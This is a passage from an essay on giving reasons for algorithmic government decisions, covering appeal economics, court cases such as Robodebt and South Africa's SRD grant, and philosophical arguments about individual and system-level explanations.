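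Giving reasons isn't enough to produce many appeals. Federal rules already require Medicare Advantage insurers to state their specific reasons for a refusal, yet nearly nine in ten refusals go unchallenged. People may lack the time, energy or help to appeal. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, interviewed people about a scenario in which a city uses an algorithm to detect illegal holiday rentals. She found that the ability to contest a decision depends heavily on other people, such as officials who will discuss the case and outsiders who can help.

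### The balance in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

American courts have a standard test for deciding how much procedure is worth the burden it imposes. George Eldridge lost his disability benefit in 1972 after officials reviewed his file, and he argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the benefit stopped. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled against him. It weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government.

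Eldridge lost partly because the agency already gave people its reasons. Justice Powell pointed out that it also told them its tentative conclusion and the main evidence, and let them see the file and reply in writing. He thought a hearing would add little to that when most cases depended on doctors' reports. The dissenting justices replied that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped, and that he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

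The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. By one count, appeals overturned 58.6 per cent of the decisions challenged at a certain stage, and by another, they overturned 3.3 per cent of all decisions. The Medicare figures have the same problem fifty years later. Any use of the *Mathews* balance therefore depends on guesses about the refusals that nobody challenged.

### The price of a correction

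Suppose the care-allowance agency refuses 10,000 families a year, 800 of them wrongly, and sends all 10,000 a bare notice. Of the 800, 10 per cent appeal and half of those win, so the agency corrects 40 mistakes. Now suppose the notice gives specific grounds, and 30 per cent of the 800 appeal and 80 per cent of those win. The agency corrects 192 mistakes, or 152 more. If the better notice costs an extra £40 per family, the agency spends £400,000 more, or about £2,600 for each extra correction.

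The general formula is

cost per extra correction = *c* ÷ [*e* × (*a*₁*w*₁ − *a*₀*w*₀)]

where *c* is the extra cost of a notice, *e* is the share of refusals that are wrong, *a* is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and *w* is the share of those appeals that succeed. The subscript 0 stands for the bare notice and 1 for the better one. In the example, that is £40 ÷ [0.08 × (0.24 − 0.05)].

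All these numbers are invented, and the answer changes a great deal with them:

| Change to the example | Extra corrections | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | £2,600 |
| Only 1 per cent of refusals are wrong | 19 | £21,100 |
| Only 11.5 per cent of wrongly refused families appeal after the better notice | 34 | £11,900 |
| Unfounded appeals double, and each appeal costs £300 | 152 | £3,900 |
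| A £2 list of the recorded facts replaces the £40 notice, 20 per cent appeal and 70 per cent win | 72 | £280 |

The third row uses the Medicare appeal rate, which may be too low here because it covers all refusals, including the correct ones. The fourth row assumes that 5 per cent of the 9,200 families whom the agency rightly refused appeal after a bare notice and 10 per cent after the better one. The better notice then leads to 460 more unfounded appeals and 160 more from families with a good case, which together cost £186,000. If reviewers wrongly allowed one in twenty of the extra unfounded appeals, they would make 23 new mistakes, compared with the 152 corrections.

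But better grounds might also reduce unfounded appeals, because a family that sees accurate facts and a clear rule may realise it has no case. If the rate of unfounded appeals fell from 5 to 3 per cent, the agency would handle slightly fewer appeals in total, and each correction would cost a little less than £2,600.

Language models could raise or lower the cost of correcting wrong decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that the system that explains a decision could also tell claimants what evidence would strengthen their case and how to appeal, which would especially help people who can't afford a lawyer. The system would need to avoid giving legal advice. If appealing became so easy that 30 per cent of the rightly refused families also appealed after the better notice, each extra correction would cost about £7,500. The agency could reduce that cost by using software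 to sort the appeals, but it would then need to know how many well-founded appeals the software rejected.

The cheap list of facts does surprisingly well in the table. The appeal and success rates are all invented, but most of the £40 presumably pays for someone to write an argument, and the parent needs only the line about nights. A list won't help a family that disputes the meaning of "most sensible", and it wouldn't by itself satisfy the legal duty to give reasons.

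Whether £2,600 per correction is too much depends on what the allowance is worth. At £80 a week, it would be about £4,200 a year, so each correction would be worth more to the family than it cost, even before counting a lost job or a missed rent payment. For the agency, though, both the £2,600 and the £4,200 a year paid to a family it had previously refused would be expenses. *Mathews* allows courts to consider the government's costs, but it would be perverse to count money the agency saves by withholding an allowance the law grants.

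### Why satisfaction is the wrong measure

The same example shows how an agency could make its letters worse while every number it monitors improves. Suppose it adds a polite general account of its scoring system to the bare notice, but no facts about the case. As in the Dublin experiment, people trust the decision more and feel less inclined to appeal. Suppose appeals fall by a fifth in every group.

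Among the 800 wrongly refused families, 64 now appeal instead of 80, and 32 win instead of 40. Among the other 9,200, 368 appeal instead of 460. The agency has 108 fewer appeals, which saves £32,400. It reverses fewer of its decisions, and its satisfaction survey improves. Its annual report would not show that eight more families are going without an allowance they should receive.

The letter spared 92 families a pointless appeal and saved the agency about £4,000, close to a year's allowance, for each correction lost. Some people might defend that trade, but the agency would be making it without knowing, and the eight families would lose out for everyone else's convenience. A notice with accurate grounds would encourage good appeals and might still discourage hopeless ones.

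The survey can't distinguish a satisfied reader who received a sound reason for a correct refusal from one who received a soothing reason for a mistake. Low satisfaction is just as hard to interpret, since a letter that shows the parent the false entry will probably make the parent furious. Fairness ratings don't show whether an agency's reasons get mistakes corrected, though they still matter if the aim is to show people respect or to find out whether they will cooperate with the agency.

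### A trial that could settle it

Evaluations of AI in the justice system seldom cover the people affected. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reviewed the evidence for the UK and found no study of what happened to people whose cases an AI-assisted process had sorted, advised on or decided. The evaluations it found focused on the people operating the tools, and relied on their own estimates of time saved and their satisfaction with the output.

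An agency could get much better evidence by randomising which refusal letter each family receives. One group would receive the current notice, a second the same notice with a general account of how the system works, and a third the recorded facts and the specific grounds. Every letter would have to meet the legal minimum. Where the law requires grounds, the trial could compare vague grounds, such as "length of employment", with grounds that give the recorded figure.

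After the appeal deadline, investigators who didn't know which letter each family had received would check a random sample of refusals from each group. They would telephone or visit the families, including those that hadn't appealed, because examining only appeals would repeat the problem with the Medicare figures. If they found that the agency had wrongly refused a family, it would pay that family arrears. The main result would be the share of wrong refusals in each group that an appeal had already corrected. The researchers would also record unfounded appeals, costs and how satisfied people were.

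The trial would be manageable if the effect were as large as in the first example. Investigators would need about 53 wrong refusals in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in corrections from 5 to 24 per cent. If 8 per cent of refusals were wrong, they would have to examine about 660 refusals per group to find that many. If the better notice raised corrections only to 9 per cent, roughly what the Medicare appeal rate implies, they would have to examine about 7,300 per group. With three groups, that is more than two years of refusals at the invented agency, so several agencies would have to run the trial together.

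## Reasons for one decision and reasons for the whole system

A trial of refusal letters can show which wording gets the most mistakes corrected, but every refusal would come from the same model and threshold. If the threshold is unlawful, the agency could send each family an accurate, well-argued letter and still have no right to refuse them. Even when a system is lawful and well tested, one person can lose money because of a false entry. Courts in Australia, the United States and South Africa have dealt with both problems.

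### Correct arithmetic and no debt

Between 2015 and 2019, under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's welfare agency demanded repayment from people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared while on benefits. But the amount of benefit depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

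Suppose a man earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims a benefit for the other half, correctly declaring that he earns nothing. His yearly income of $13,000 averages to $500 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden $500 in each of the 13 fortnights he was out of work. The agency asks for its money back unless he can find his old payslips.

A letter could set this out without error even though the man owes nothing. The $13,000 figure is correct, the division is correct, and a cryptographic proof could confirm that the agency used the same method for everyone.

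Deanna Amato, who had received one of these demands, sued. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the Federal Court of Australia declared that averaged income was not enough evidence to conclude that she owed the debt. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class action settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, had already ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The agency didn't appeal, the tribunal didn't publish the rulings, and the scheme continued for more than two years. The people who won these cases got the right result, but hardly anyone else learned that they could make the same argument.

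### Scores nobody could check and a rule nobody announced

The Houston teachers won less in 2017 than accounts of their case often suggest. Judge Stephen Smith rejected their claim that the scoring system was irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools that are only slightly effective. But he let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial, because they had no way to check their scores. Even their expert, who had more access than any teacher would get, couldn't reproduce the scores.

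The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a mistake, because correcting one teacher's score meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score. So even with a constitutionally acceptable system, the district could have wronged a teacher whose score was false. The case settled before trial that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers couldn't verify.

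An Arkansas state programme pays carers to help disabled people at home. Nurses used to judge how many hours of care each person needed. In 2016 the state began feeding nurses' assessments into an algorithm, which put each person in a group with a fixed number of hours. Many people lost hours, and the nurses could not restore them.

The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm in November 2017, and a trial judge ruled against it permanently the following May because the state had not properly told the public, before adopting the rule, that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. The lawsuit also revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which mostly lowered people's hours. A letter listing someone's answers might have helped expose that error, but no letter could have made up for the lack of proper public notice.

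### Automated vetting in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to adults with little or no income. The social security agency checks applicants against government databases, such as tax and unemployment-insurance records, and asks banks how much money the applicants received. If an applicant's deposits in a month exceed R624, the agency refuses the grant.

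On 23 January 2025, in *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court in Pretoria held both checks unconstitutional. Judge Twala (2025) noted that the parties agreed the databases were unreliable, because people stayed on them after their circumstances changed. The bank check treated every deposit as income, even a one-off gift or money held for a relative. Twala ruled that "income" in the regulations means money received regularly from work, business or investments. He found that the database check unfairly excluded people who qualified, and that the bank check breached the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance.

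A refusal could have read "you received R700 last month and the limit is R624". This reason would have been specific, true and easy to verify, but it would have relied on the wrong meaning of income. An appeal would not have helped much, because the regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence. The government accepted that this appeal rule was too narrow, and Twala struck it down.

He also asked the government to justify the system as a whole. He relied on an earlier Constitutional Court ruling that a government defending a social policy must disclose its research, the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choice. The R624 limit had once matched the food poverty line, the official estimate of what a person needs to buy enough food. By 2023 that line had risen to R760 while the limit stayed the same, and the government gave no reason for no longer matching the two.

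The government said the checks prevented fraud and waste. Twala concluded that they were really meant to reduce the number of recipients and save money. More than 18.3 million people were thought to qualify, but the government had budgeted for only 10.5 million. If he was right, the government's stated reason for the whole system was not its real reason, and no applicant could have discovered this from a single refusal.

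The ruling isn't final. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported on 25 November that the court had still not given judgment. An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, and the agency was still checking bank accounts every month when the case was heard.

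According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the agency's lawyer said that the system had about 15 million people in it, that having humans process them would cause "administrative paralysis", and that anyone wrongly excluded could appeal. The campaigners' lawyer replied that if the government wanted fewer recipients, it should openly change the criteria for the grant.

The agency has a fair point about scale, since nobody could interview 15 million people a month. But it could let the software approve claims and have staff examine only the refusals that people dispute with new evidence. The campaigners' point would still hold if the software made no mistakes, because voters can't judge a spending limit that the government presents as a fraud check.

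### Reasons owed to the public

All four systems were simpler than a modern machine-learning model, and Robodebt's central calculation was simple division. Citizens who never received a demand still had an interest in knowing that their government was making that calculation. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, but also to the person affected.

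He argues that equals can accept some of them having power over others only if those with power follow agreed limits and have the community's authorisation. The community can't enforce those limits or withdraw its authorisation if it can't tell how officials are using their power. So a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether officials have the right to use their power and are using it properly.

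Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret computer system to appoint 1,000 litter constables. The system keeps no record of its choices, so the next day none of the constables can prove they were appointed. If one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, the order seems to carry no authority, even though the town meant to grant it.

On this view, officials must be able to explain, when asked, which rules a system applies, what data it uses, whether it treats similar people alike and who is responsible for it. They should also say whether small changes to the data, or a switch to an equally good model, would change the results. Lazar cites Robodebt as a case where an explanation revealed a rule that the government had no right to apply. Officials don't have to explain every decision to everyone, and where secrecy is necessary, as with military systems, they can give the explanation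 to the public's representatives in private.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh starts from the individual in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues that people need to plan around the rules that institutions apply to them, and to object when an institution makes a mistake or treats them unfairly. This informed self-advocacy, as she calls it, requires knowing how the rules produced a decision and what is supposed to justify them. Lazar considers her argument complementary to his, and the two overlap in practice. Someone who used Vredenburgh's right against Robodebt would have learned about averaging, which concerned everyone in the scheme.

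In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk is more suspicious of explanations that help people one at a time. Suppose parents learned from a child-protection algorithm that they could keep their child if they moved house or had mental health treatment. They would have little choice but to make those changes, and no way to ask why they mattered. The explanation would help them keep their child, but it would also give the state more control over their lives.

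Publishing technical details creates a different kind of dependence, because most people need experts to interpret them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania released an unusual amount of information about the tool it uses to screen reports of child abuse and neglect. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased, and Pamuk points out that no democratic process has addressed the dispute.

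Pamuk wants officials to justify the system as a whole instead. They would publicly defend what the system aims to predict or achieve, how well its developers trained it to do that, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. Citizens could then challenge those choices through hearings, legislatures, protests or the press.

One of Pamuk's examples is the algorithm that assigned A-level grades to British school leavers in 2020, after their exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It relied partly on each school's past results. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. Pamuk says the public could see whom to blame because the government explained its choices, including its wish to prevent grade inflation. The head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant lost their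 jobs.

I think this example also supports giving reasons for individual decisions. Students could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions, so they knew something had gone wrong before they understood the system. Pamuk's criticism of counterfactuals is strongest for those that amount to advice on how to live, and weaker for those that point to a mistake in the file, as with the parent's missing nights.

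### Two replies

John Rawls's idea of public reason requires people with power to justify that power on grounds that reasonable citizens could accept. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure infers that organisations should have to explain any algorithmic decision that seriously affects someone's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. One reply is that officials can justify a system to the public without being able to explain how it works.

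In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva (2023) disagrees in the case of medicine. Da Silva argues that the public is owed good reasons for allowing a medical tool and a chance to challenge them, and that clinical trials and safety reviews can supply these even if the tool is opaque.

This seems right for a tool whose results doctors can measure. A trial can show whether patients live longer, and Lazar adds that patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. A benefits agency, however, saves money when it refuses a claim, and no trial can show who is "most sensible" to care for a child. System-level justifications are still compatible with Da Silva's reply, which shows that an agency could defend its target, threshold and error rate without tracing how the model reached each score.

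Stone and Mittelstadt's *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) raises the separate problem of whether the right person holds the power. The paper calls this "legitimacy", while Lazar calls it "authority". Accuracy, fairness and efficiency don't establish legitimacy. For example, being able to invest a friend's savings better than they do doesn't entitle you to take them over. Public acceptance doesn't establish legitimacy either, because people can be wrong about who deserves their trust.

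Stone and Mittelstadt accept that an institution with a legitimate power can often keep using it when it automates. Its legitimacy comes into question again when the power changes or somebody else acquires part of it, such as a company whose engineers make policy choices while building the system. A reason for the whole system therefore has to include who approved those choices and what entitled them to do so.

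Stone and Mittelstadt also doubt that public reason can settle how to balance different kinds of error. Preventing one crime may mean detaining some defendants who would never reoffend, and reasonable people disagree about how many a court may detain. Stone and Mittelstadt cautiously favour democratic authorisation, which gives citizens equal influence over such choices even when they can't agree.

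### What the care-allowance agency would publish

A system-level reason for the care-allowance model would use much of the second-order data that an agency needs for hard-look review. It would add why officials made each choice and who has to answer for it. An honest version, with invented details, might read:

> The law grants care allowance when a child needs care at home and a parent is the most sensible person to give it. Since January we have refused claims that a statistical model scores below 0.50. We introduced the model because families were waiting five months for a decision. The score estimates how likely an experienced caseworker would have been to grant the claim. We chose this target because we have no record of which past families really qualified. The model therefore repeats our caseworkers' habits, including bad ones. We set the threshold at 0.50 because we treat a wrongful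 refusal as no worse than a wrongful payment. We trained the model on claims from the past six years. Our form did not ask about care at night until last year, so many files leave it out. We tested the model on 10,000 claims after visiting every family. It refused 400 of the 9,000 families who qualified and paid 100 of the 1,000 who did not. It refused 240 of the 300 qualifying families whose files left out care at night, and 160 of the other 8,700 qualifying families. The director of the agency approved the model and the threshold, and will answer questions about them at a public meeting on 12 May.

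Few agencies would want to publish this, because it shows that the agency applied a threshold that is not in the statute and that the model learned what caseworkers used to do rather than what the law requires.

The sentence about the threshold matters more than it may seem. Suppose that the score is the true probability that a family qualifies, and that a wrongful refusal is *k* times as bad as a wrongful payment. For a family with probability *p*, refusing does an expected harm of *kp*, and paying does an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Paying is better when *kp* is larger than 1 − *p*, so the threshold should be

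1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *k* is 1 and the threshold is 0.50. If leaving a qualifying family without money is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the parent's claim succeeds with a score of 0.38 despite the false entry, as it would with any *k* above about 1.6. With a lower threshold, the agency would also pay more families who don't qualify. Nothing in the parent's file determines what *k* should be, and a data scientist has no special authority to choose it. The legislature could set it, or the agency could propose a figure and consult the public, if the statute allows a threshold at all.

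### Whether the public statement can replace the letter

Only the letter tells the parent that the agency's file records no care at night. But the letter makes this false entry look like an isolated mistake, while the public statement shows that the model usually fails families with this gap in their files. With both, the parent has evidence of the mistake and a good argument for having a caseworker look at the claim again.

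Sometimes the system-level reason is nearly all a person needs. If a popular school allocates places by lottery, a rejected family mainly needs to know why the school uses a lottery and whether it ran the draw honestly. The individual reason is only that their number wasn't drawn. The same is true of the 5 per cent of airport passengers whom officers search at random. But most decisions about benefits, credit and jobs depend on facts about the person, and an organisation can get those facts wrong even when it has justified its system well. For these decisions, a system-level reason can only supplement the individual one.

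The two also need a connection that Robodebt lacked. When a tribunal finds a fault that probably affects other people's decisions too, the agency should have to appeal or look for the same fault in its other decisions, and the tribunal should publish the ruling. In the agency's test, a ruling about one family's missing nights would lead it to reopen the other 239 refusals with the same gap in the file.
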